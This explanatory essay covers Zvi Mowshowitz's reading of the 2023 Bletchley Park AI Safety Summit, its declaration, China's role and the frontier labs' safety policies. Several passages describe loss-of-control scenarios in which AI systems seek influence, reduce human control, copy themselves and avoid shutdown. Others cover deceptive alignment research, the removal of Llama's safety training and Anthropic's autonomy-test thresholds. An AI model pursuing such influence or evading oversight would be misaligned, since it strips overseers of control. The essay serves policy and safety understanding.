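# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit of November 2023

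## The summit, the UK's preparations and Zvi's newsletter

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first meeting of governments about the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister, both spoke. Karim Beguir, who runs the AI company InstaDeep, wrote that he was joining heads of government as one of a hundred researchers and technology leaders. At the end Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, interviewed Elon Musk about AI for forty minutes.

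Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had shared five objectives on 10 September. He wanted governments to reach a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and the need to act, and to agree on a process for working together afterwards. He also wanted to identify safety measures for individual organisations, areas where countries could collaborate on safety, and examples of the good that safe AI could do around the world. None of the objectives called for binding rules. The organisers later reported that they had achieved all their goals, but a declaration, some published company policies and a date for the next meeting would largely meet these objectives.

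The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), a press release from the week before the summit, narrowed the agenda to two main dangers. One was misuse by people outside governments, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons. The other was loss of control, where an AI system acts on its own in ways that do not fit human intentions or values. Bias, crime, online safety and the disruption of elections had a smaller place in the discussions.

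*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop qualifying when better ones appear. In October 2023 the term meant mainly large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It left out powerful systems with one narrow skill, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

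A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity as a whole. An existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. If an engineered pandemic killed fifty million people, the survivors could learn from it and change the rules. After an existential failure, nobody could correct the mistake, so waiting for the first disaster and then fixing its cause does not work. Zvi Mowshowitz's main complaint about the summit is that its declaration acknowledged catastrophic risk but not existential risk.

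### Zvi's newsletter

Zvi writes a widely read newsletter on AI, with a long numbered post each week and separate posts for big events. In the weekly posts, he sorts the news under recurring headings, starting with what language models are useful for and moving through jobs and regulation to "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

Zvi usually quotes a source at length, often in full, and answers it passage by passage. Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and attended the summit, posted a long account of it, which he reprinted in full with his replies in between. Where she reported a study in which models suggested "diplomat" to affluent users 90% of the time and "historian" to poor ones 75% of the time, he asked whether this was bias or simply good advice, given how much money helps a diplomat. A few lines later he strongly agreed with her about legal liability for developers. Readers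 get many small verdicts and have to work out his overall judgement from them. The method also depends on the quality of his sources. Zvi followed the summit from a distance, through documents, videos and attendees' posts, and he admitted that an outsider finds it hard to tell mere talk from progress.

Mowshowitz's smaller judgments rest on a settled worry about existential risk that does not depend on a machine rebellion. In the week after the summit, he explained it in economic terms, supposing that AI systems become more capable and productive than people, that they can copy themselves, and that their owners set them to compete for resources. New jobs may still appear as old ones go, but the AI systems do those too. Any company or government that keeps slower human minds in its decisions then falls behind those that do not, and control passes to the AI systems gradually, through steps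 that each look sensible. He otherwise believes in markets and technology. He shares the common fear that regulation will stifle the industry or lock in bad rules, and said that without that fear he would press for action on AI much faster.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October

A week before the summit, Sunak set out the government's case in a speech at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that the easy speech would be about the opportunities, then turned to the risks. In the full transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he warns that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. "In the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely,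 through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He also read out a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier that year, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited parts of the speech.

Immediately after using the word "extinction", Sunak said this was not a risk that people needed to lose sleep over "right now", because there was a real debate about it and some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders still had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be incredibly serious, however unlikely the risk, and the technology's own developers were giving the warnings.

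He proposed testing AI models. Only the companies were checking the safety of their models, he said, and nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". He announced an AI Safety Institute, which he called the world's first, to examine new types of AI for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. He defended inviting China by saying that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. He also proposed an international panel to report on the state of AI science, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The rest of the speech was about growth, and covered spending of almost £1 billion on a supercomputer, £2.5 billion on quantum computers, and £100 million on using AI to find treatments for previously incurable diseases.

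The UK's plans deliberately included no new laws. Sunak asked how anyone could write laws that make sense for something they do not yet fully understand. This is a fair objection to detailed rules, but it is less persuasive against simply requiring developers to show that a model is safe, because a lack of understanding would then be a reason not to release it. That week Zvi shared a YouGov poll for the AI Safety Communications Centre in which 83% of the British public favoured such a requirement. Opinion was more divided on China, with 42% wanting cooperation on AI rules even with countries that may be hostile and 32% preferring to work only with allies. Zvi gave polls like this limited weight. He thought most people's opinions on AI were instinctive and shallow, and noted that few voters treated the subject as a priority.

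### The discussion papers

On the day of the speech, the government published its analysis of the risks in three parts. The main part was the discussion paper that defines frontier AI. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype. They only gave comments, and the paper carries a notice that it represents neither their views nor government policy.

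Much of the paper explains why the risks are hard to measure. A model's skill at predicting the next word improves steadily as developers use more computing power and data, but nobody could predict which abilities would come with it. Users kept finding abilities that testing before release had missed. The UK government called safety testing ad hoc, with no established standards or scientific grounding. It compared the incentives to those behind carbon emissions, because a company that releases an unsafe model bears only part of the harm, and competition pushes each developer to move faster than it might like.

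The paper groups the harms into three categories. Societal harms include a polluted information environment, lost jobs and bias. Misuse includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. The third category is loss of control, which could happen in two ways that can reinforce each other. In the first, people hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and taking control back becomes harder as the economy comes to depend on them. In the second, AI systems themselves act to gain influence. To do so, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal that its developers never intended, since many goals are easier to reach with fewer humans in the way. The paper finds early signs of the ability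 in manipulation and hacking, but none that posed a significant risk in 2023. That year's AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often got stuck in loops.

The chapter is worded so carefully that it lends support to opposing views. It says many experts think the likelihood of losing control is very low, while many are concerned that it is a real possibility and "could be permanent and catastrophic". It ends by calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The introduction is perhaps stranger, because the government names the overarching risk as a loss of trust in the technology, which would deny future generations its benefits. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would find it odd to rank that risk first.

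The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the Government Office for Science produced with help from more than 50 experts, concludes that there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts see it as highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, led its report with the annex's conclusion. One pathway it highlighted from the annex was a self-improving system that can pursue goals in the physical world without oversight and works against human interests.

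Annex A also reports wide disagreement among the experts. Their estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and the annex notes that many of those who called it imminent had a commercial interest in it. Its five scenarios for 2030 include one in which open-source developers, late in the decade, combine existing tools into highly autonomous agents that anyone can use, and another in which automation in a few sectors causes a public backlash. The scenarios exclude new government interventions and any largely benign future so that policymakers could test their plans against difficult conditions. The longer version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, was added to the set as Annex C only in April 2025. The office's later update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, reports that departments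 across government have used the original scenarios widely.

The remaining part, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, draws on intelligence assessments and looks only about two years ahead. It warns that the spread of AI-made images, audio and video could weaken democratic engagement and public trust in government institutions. It also judges that regulation around the world is incomplete and very likely to miss future developments. That finding was awkward for the prime minister, who explained on the day it was published why he would not rush to regulate.

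Zvi gave the main paper one short paragraph in his weekly post. He called it remarkably good for a government document, especially for its plain language, though he noted that one could quibble about omissions. He highlighted the two routes to loss of control. Qiu reported a general view at the summit that people were more likely to give models too much control than to have it taken from them. Zvi agreed and added that people will do so as soon as it benefits them.

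### The Frontier AI Taskforce

The testing that Sunak promised already had a small staff. Earlier in 2023, the government had set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce, to build a research team that could assess risks from frontier AI. That summer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that the taskforce prioritize evaluations of frontier models, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The newsletter *Navigating AI Risks* recommended that it concentrate on influencing companies and other governments, and stay out of direct research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

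Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, published its second progress report just before the summit, when the Taskforce was 18 weeks old. Unusually, he measured progress by his staff's combined research experience. When he arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher full time. After 11 weeks the team had 50 years of experience, and by the second report it had 150. Hogarth called recruitment the hardest part of the job, since the government could not match what AI companies pay and had to attract people with its mission instead. He had nonetheless hired Jade Leung, who had led work on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped run the largest public exercise in attacking generative AI models to find their flaws.

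The Taskforce had also partnered with Apollo Research and OpenMined. Apollo would help it look for dangerous failures in language models, especially deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. OpenMined would work on infrastructure that lets government and outside researchers collaborate on safety. Several large companies had promised in June to give the Taskforce early and deeper access to their models, and Hogarth was still working with them to secure it. For computing power, the Taskforce had helped launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

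For the first day of the summit, his team prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Qiu described one she saw there, in which a language model invented personas for a fake university, wrote everyday posts for them with misinformation mixed in, produced code to create a thousand such profiles, and talked with other users in real time.

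Zvi thought the Taskforce was building a very strong team despite government salaries and rules. He was less impressed by the rest of Hogarth's report, which he wrote was good diplomatic talk and the right thing to say in all worlds, so it gave little insight. If a chair would write the same confident report whether the work was going well or badly, reading it should hardly change anyone's estimate of which is true. The years of experience are better evidence, since Hogarth could not have reported them without making the hires. But they measure the Taskforce's staff rather than its results, and Zvi was waiting for progress tangible enough to keep the government's support, and then for the ability to carry out work that matters.

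On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. Zvi called the timing unfortunate because many people thought the order somewhat overshadowed the summit.

The order also took up his week. He published a close reading of it and a collection of reactions to it. In his weekly post, he put off discussing the summit and the safety policies companies had filed for it, saying they needed their own posts. He published his post on the summit later in November, when he had the final text of the declaration.

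## Zvi's reading of the Bletchley Declaration and of China's part in it

Zvi reprinted the Bletchley Declaration in full and replied to it. His replies start out impatient, become almost enthusiastic in the middle and end in mild approval, though the declaration's wording is about equally cautious throughout.

### The text, part by part

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with the good that AI could do for health, education, food security and the climate. It then lists familiar concerns about the risks of AI in daily life, including bias, privacy and transparency, without ranking them. Zvi called all this "highly unobjectionable", granted that somebody had to say it, and asked whether there was any actual content.

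The content starts with the fourth paragraph, on frontier AI. It defines the term a little more broadly than the government's discussion paper does, including some narrow systems that could cause harm. The signatories see two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. In the document's strongest sentence, they warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Zvi thought the paragraph was far from complete but about as good as such a declaration was reasonably going to get. He wrote that "catastrophic" is not as good as "existential" or "extinction" but "will have to do".

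Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on a blunter draft of the Declaration dated 16 October. Several of its phrases were softened over the following two weeks.

| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
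| harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" | harm from the "most significant capabilities" |
| "potentially dangerous" frontier AI | "potentially harmful" frontier AI |

The change in the first row matters most. The draft describes something an AI system might do, while the final wording could cover a chatbot that misreads an instruction. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still uses the old language, "potentially dangerous", where it paraphrases the declaration. In the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote, "catastrophic" is already the strongest word, so Britain may never have asked the other governments to accept "existential".

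Zvi liked the declaration's fifth paragraph most. For AI in general, countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws. For the risks of frontier AI, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation. Zvi read this as an intention to set up two regimes, with each country choosing its own approach to ordinary AI and all of them acting together on frontier AI. He noted that the text still played down the dangers, but called it very good progress and said he would have been thrilled to hear of it six months earlier.

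That reading is generous. The joint promise is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and the later agenda for frontier AI again allows approaches to differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. Governments therefore kept much the same freedom over frontier AI as over everything else, though they also promised to keep working on it together.

Zvi was unsure what concrete action might follow from the declaration's passage on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, but he liked it because he expects that even modest efforts to spread everyday uses of AI will improve lives and reduce inequality. The signatories also affirm that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them, and they "encourage" openness about plans to measure and control harmful capabilities. Zvi called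 this generic talk that did not reflect the degree of danger, though it pointed in the right direction.

Under the closing agenda, the countries will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each will develop policies in light of them, with more transparency from companies, better tests and more expertise inside government. They also promise to support an international research network and look forward to meeting again in 2024. Zvi's paraphrase was that risks exist, so the countries will develop policies to deal with them. He would have hoped for better but was happy with it for now.

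The declaration places no legal duty on its signatories to act (UKTN, 2023), and its wording creates little moral duty either. The main verbs are "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage", and "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times. The declaration sets no deadline and no threshold at which a government must step in, and it creates no body to check on progress. A government that came to the next meeting and contributed to some research could fairly claim to have kept its word.

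### The signatories and China

Since the declaration requires so little, much of its value lies in who signed it. Zvi observed that everyone who had released an important model or otherwise played a large role in AI seemed to be on the list. The list includes nearly all the relevant Western countries, and he also picked out Israel, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and, "most importantly", China. New Zealand joined a year later. The main exception was Russia, and North Korea was possibly another. Zvi thought that a framework able to stop dangerous development everywhere would eventually need both countries, and that China's full support would make them far easier to bring in.

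Zvi thought China was the key because people use competition to justify building larger models. Qiu had met people at the summit who wanted to keep doing so "because opponents won't stop". Zvi answered that anyone who says this is the opponent who won't stop, and asked whether they had tried being willing to stop if others did too. An agreement between Britain and the United States cannot test that offer. Zvi called such an agreement the lowest of low-hanging fruit, and said that only China's involvement could produce something that would last. Qiu thought that without China the summit might have been theatre. Zvi added that China's safety policies were ahead of the West's, though its models were far behind, and that Western policymakers needed to understand that China wanted to work together.

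This was visible in the opening session, where Wu Zhaohui and Gina Raimondo spoke on the same stage. Zvi put it under the heading "Someone Picked Up the Phone". In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Raimondo recalled that the superpowers had worked together on safeguards in the nuclear age and said countries could look for global solutions "even as nations compete vigorously". Wu called for a risk-based testing system and said AI must always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have a larger say in governing AI, as Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported.

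Other parts of Wu's speech were less conciliatory. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use the technology. Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the United States had tightened two weeks before the summit. Drexel thought cooperation unlikely. He said American diplomats find that China puts its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of common interests such as climate and space debris. In response, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, cited the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to while their relations were bad. Zvi's hopes for China depend on such cooperation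 being possible despite bad relations, since he was not counting on a general improvement.

China's place at the summit was also limited. Beforehand, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries (Fortune, 2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) reports that Wu did attend closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged it at the time. But the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which sets out the plan for governments to test new models, lists the leaders of ten countries or blocs besides Britain, and China is not among them. The Chinese government had therefore endorsed the general principles but stayed outside the summit's most practical arrangement. Zvi was very glad that China took part but judged that this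 was still a long way from any concrete joint policy.

### The scientists' joint statement

On 31 October, the day before the summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists published a statement that went much further than the governments did. They had met earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, convened the meeting with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has nineteen signatories, four of them at Chinese institutions.

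They warn that future systems may escape human control altogether, and that even systems which do what their designers intend could weaken existing institutions. Taken together, they write, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Their demands are specific:

- Governments should require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and should monitor large data centres.
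- Independent auditors should check the security and safety of frontier models.
- Governments should define red lines. If a system crosses one, its operators must shut it down at once, along with every copy.
- Developers of the most advanced models should satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems will not cross those lines.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

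"This is the real thing", Zvi wrote, but he had two reservations. One concerned the Chinese version, which he examined with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4's output suggested that the Chinese was stronger on red lines and bureaucratic process, and Zvi worried that its mention of existential risk was briefer. That worry looks unfounded, because the Chinese sentence is as complete as the English one and, read literally, firmer. It states that AI *will* (将) pose an existential risk, where the English has "may". GPT-4 was right about process, since developers must obtain the regulators' approval under the Chinese text but are only asked to satisfy the regulators under the English.

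Zvi's other reservation was that a statement like this is only as strong as its signatories. People said that Yao and Zhang helped shape China's AI strategy, but he did not know how much weight to give that. Drexel was similarly unsure how to interpret a separate paper of 26 October, in which Yao and other Chinese academics called for tighter regulation. The Chinese authorities do not usually welcome such public demands, so Drexel would not have been surprised if the academics had cleared the paper with officials first. He told Henshall that such approval could mean that officials shared the concern, or that joining the safety discussion suited Beijing in other ways, for instance by giving it time to catch up.

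Some evidence suggests that the scientists were heard. One of the signatories, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired a roundtable at the summit and called in his closing remarks for an international network of AI safety institutes, as ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found growing evidence that the Chinese leadership knew of potentially catastrophic risks from AI and was considering what to do about them. The scientists also kept meeting through IDAIS, the series of dialogues that began at Ditchley, with sessions in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. Zvi wanted to know whether Yao or Zhang had changed any government decision, and none of this establishes that they did.

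### Sunak's closing speech

In October, Sunak had read out the experts' statement on extinction. At the end of the summit he used neither "extinction" nor "existential", and Zvi found the omission conspicuous and "deeply disappointing". Zvi presumed that Sunak was protecting the consensus, and hoped to hear him affirm the existential risks again soon.

The speech itself is somewhat better than that suggests. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the delegates had considered everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". That comes close to existential risk, but he mentioned it only as a subject of discussion, then celebrated the agreement. He recalled that some people had said Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never reach an agreement with China, and said that "both were wrong".

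A reporter then asked Sunak, who had advised people not to lose sleep over existential risk, when they should start. Sunak repeated his reason from October, that the matter was still being debated, and The National (2023) quoted him as saying "we can't be certain". Zvi replied that experts disagreeing over whether something could kill everyone does not seem like a reason to sleep well. He agreed with Sunak that governments should act despite the uncertainty, and added that losing sleep here means acting.

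Control AI, a campaign group that wants governments to restrict the most advanced AI, was harsher. It faulted the declaration for leaving out extinction, and Sunak for dropping the subject after having been so clear about it before. The group had published its standard in advance in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which sorted the summit's possible results into "insufficient", "adequate" and "excellent". Even an "adequate" result required every participant to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk, and to agree in principle that developers must prove very advanced systems safe before building them. The summit failed by that standard, but the standard is demanding. *Taking control* also called for a worldwide ban on training models with more than a fixed amount of computing power, set at around the size of ChatGPT, except inside a single international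 laboratory. Because the scale was drawn up with that goal in mind, it gives almost no credit for a first agreement.

### The official summaries

Zvi complained that the UK government's official summary of the whole summit, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), mentioned neither existential nor catastrophic risk. People had discussed things and agreed that risk exists, he wrote, "but as with the declaration, not the risks that count". The complaint is literally correct, since neither word occurs in the summary, which reports progress on each of the summit's five objectives.

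The second half of the complaint is less fair. Participants found loss of control, misuse and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and the summary lists loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all". It also records several ideas for discussion at later summits that are bolder than anything in the declaration. Some participants suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted any AI in critical infrastructure to have an infallible off-switch. Several thought that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law.

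The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mentions existential risk by name in its notes on the first day's eight roundtables. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Her group concluded that current models pose no existential risk, because they need human prompting and generally fail at long plans. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But, like the government's Annex A, they could not rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. They thought it might be suitable to act soon, with tighter restrictions on some parts of frontier development or "potentially even a pause", though governments would first have to be able to stop bad actors from getting round such measures.

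That is much closer to what Zvi was asking for, but his post does not mention it. It carries less weight than the declaration because it is a chair's account of one conversation, and no government signed it. Readers could also draw on it selectively. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank reported that delegates saw current systems as easily controlled and not an existential risk, but he left out the warning about future systems and the possible pause.

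Zvi was also right that some of the sessions produced little. He called one published output from 2 November "highly content-free". The phrase fits that day's roundtable notes in a second UK government publication, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The notes cover skills, trust, disinformation and the Sustainable Development Goals, but contain nothing on losing control of AI.

### A broad agreement or a clear warning

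The argument for the softer wording is that it got everyone to sign. A declaration signed only by Britain and a few allies could have named extinction but changed nothing in Beijing, where Zvi most wanted a change. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, similarly weighed the wording against the list of signatories. The contributor gave the wording "maybe B+" because it stopped short of mentioning AI takeover or the death of everyone, but thought the number and importance of the countries that signed were very good.

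This defence assumes that the word "existential" would have put governments off signing, which nobody has shown. Zvi offered his own explanation of Sunak's silence only as a guess. Wu asked for permanent human control of AI, and leading Chinese scientists had just signed a text containing the word, so even China, the most obvious candidate, might not have objected to it. Hall and Ray, who thought the summit gave existential risk too much room, even suspected that rivals find it easier to unite over vague long-term dangers than over present ones such as election disinformation. The word also no longer had a single meaning. The roundtable on society called AI's effects "an existential threat to democracy", and Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the summit, asked whether losing a healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm was not existential for the patient. If the declaration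 had used the word without defining it, each government could have signed with its own meaning in mind.

The case against the softer wording is that a risk that leaves no second chance calls for stronger safeguards than the research and tests that make up most of the declaration's agenda. The scientists, who did name existential risk, asked for proof of safety in advance and for a way to shut systems down. Such safeguards can be discussed without naming that risk, since participants at Bletchley also discussed proof of safety in advance, and the Chair's summary records this without the word "existential". But they only raised the idea, and a campaigner who wants it enacted can quote the declaration's twenty-eight governments on catastrophic harm but not on extinction.

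Zvi accepted the agreement but still complained that it didn't go far enough. "We've gotten up to catastrophic risks", he wrote in reply to Hogarth. "We still need to fully get to existential." That seems a better response than Control AI's, mainly because the declaration wasn't binding. Including the word "existential" would not have obliged any government to act in November 2023, and governments that agreed to "catastrophic" could still adopt the stronger word later.

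## The company safety policies filed for the summit

Zvi found the companies' safety policies more useful than most of the summit's diplomacy. In *On the UK Summit* (2023), he called the effort to obtain them an "area of strong substance". Once a company publishes its policy, outsiders can compare it with its rivals' policies, press for a better one, and ask governments to fix the gaps or turn the good parts into law.

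The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out five days before the summit and describes 42 practices in nine areas. That July, many companies had already made promises in six of the areas, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-made content. The most ambitious area is "responsible capability scaling". A company that follows it decides in advance how much risk it would accept, names the safeguards that each level of risk requires, and prepares to pause if they are not ready. Its thresholds should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed them. The government called the list a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any of it. A companion page links to the safety policies of seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,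 Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The grades

Fifteen researchers graded these answers, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published the grades. Zvi reprinted them under a heading that credited them to the UK, although the government had not graded anyone. In *AI Safety Policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it may have met and none for each it failed to meet, so a perfect score was 84.

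| Company | Score | Zvi's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Best, with a real policy that is still incomplete |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Some good ideas, little that is concrete |
| Microsoft | 75% | Leaves the hard part to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 74% | Clearly second, with good principles but no commitments |
| Amazon | 58% | Generic corporate language |
| Meta | 48% | No intention of acting responsibly |
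| Inflection | Not graded | No content |

Zvi objected that this was "grading on a curve one answer at a time", and that "reality does not grade on a curve". The researchers did not literally use a curve, since they marked every company against the same fixed list. But the government had compiled that list from things that some companies already did and others that academics and campaigners were considering. A high score therefore means that a company did well by the standards of 2023, which may be far from safe.

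Zvi's objection to marking each answer separately was stronger. Microsoft scored a point higher than OpenAI, although its answer on capability scaling referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing. All six companies met the criterion of conducting safety research, though the researchers conceded that its wording might be too vague. A reader of Zvi's post complained that some of those companies were more than a hundred times better at such research than others.

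MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) is harsher. Nate Soares, who wrote it, leads MIRI, which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He would have given every company an F, though he put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, thought the two were about equal and doubted that the documents could settle much. He asked whether it mattered that one company paid up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000. He thought a serious judgement would have to look at the companies' track records.

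### Zvi's ranking

Zvi gave his own ranking in a separate post on 5 December. He put OpenAI second by a substantial margin because it made catastrophic risk central to its answer. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which would cover cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves. Zvi also credited the company for its caution in spending more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. OpenAI (2023) described some of those tests, in which outside testers found that GPT-4 could shorten research into dangerous weapons, in some cases by several hours, but was not enough on its own to let someone build one. But OpenAI set no numerical thresholds for risk in the filing and did not explain which test result would lead to which action, so Zvi thought the policy committed it to nothing.

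DeepMind's filing relied heavily on Google's general AI principles from 2018, which Zvi thought addressed misuse and everyday harms but largely missed catastrophic risk. He liked DeepMind's plan to predict a model's abilities before training and check during training that the model was not exceeding the prediction, but DeepMind did not explain what it would do if a model exceeded it. Zvi acknowledged that Amazon was not building frontier models at the time and so had less need of a real policy.

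He was hardest on Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run and alter it. Zvi noted that people could undo Llama's safety training in about two hours, and that Meta could do nothing about a model once it was released. In its filing, Meta (2023) promised to protect its unreleased weights. Under the heading on monitoring misuse after release, it only referred readers to its previous answer.

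Meta argued that openness makes AI safer because thousands of outside contributors can find problems and help fix them. It had tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that it had found little and dealt with what it did find. It had also entered the model in a public event where more than 2,500 hackers attacked several companies' systems. This is a reasonable case for releasing Llama 2, but a weaker one for releasing more capable models, because a flaw found after release remains in every copy already downloaded. Meta accepted that open release does not suit every model, but Zvi faulted it for refusing to promise to hold back even a sufficiently capable one.

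### How Anthropic's policy worked

Anthropic was the only one of the seven with a finished policy on capability scaling. It had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, following an idea that Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, were developing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies which abilities a developer can handle safely with its present safeguards, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without better safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wanted the definition to refer to what a developer *claims* it can handle, and Zvi agreed.

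Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is at ASL-1. The best models of 2023 were at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

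Each level requires two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures, which protect the weights from theft and keep the model from escaping, had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures govern how people may use the model. At ASL-3, criminals should be unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and a hostile state should be able to do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could not release an ASL-3 model until experts had tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed.

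Anthropic would test a model at every fourfold rise in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) to see whether it was approaching the next level. The autonomy test was a set of tasks that a model would need to manage to gather resources and survive on its own. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered a warning. This rule is cautious, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of passing a task.

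Anthropic also wanted the alarm to go off while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. If a model narrowly avoids the alarm in one test, its effective compute will have grown only fourfold by the next, so the alarm will go off before the model becomes dangerous. This only works if abilities grow fairly smoothly as compute rises.

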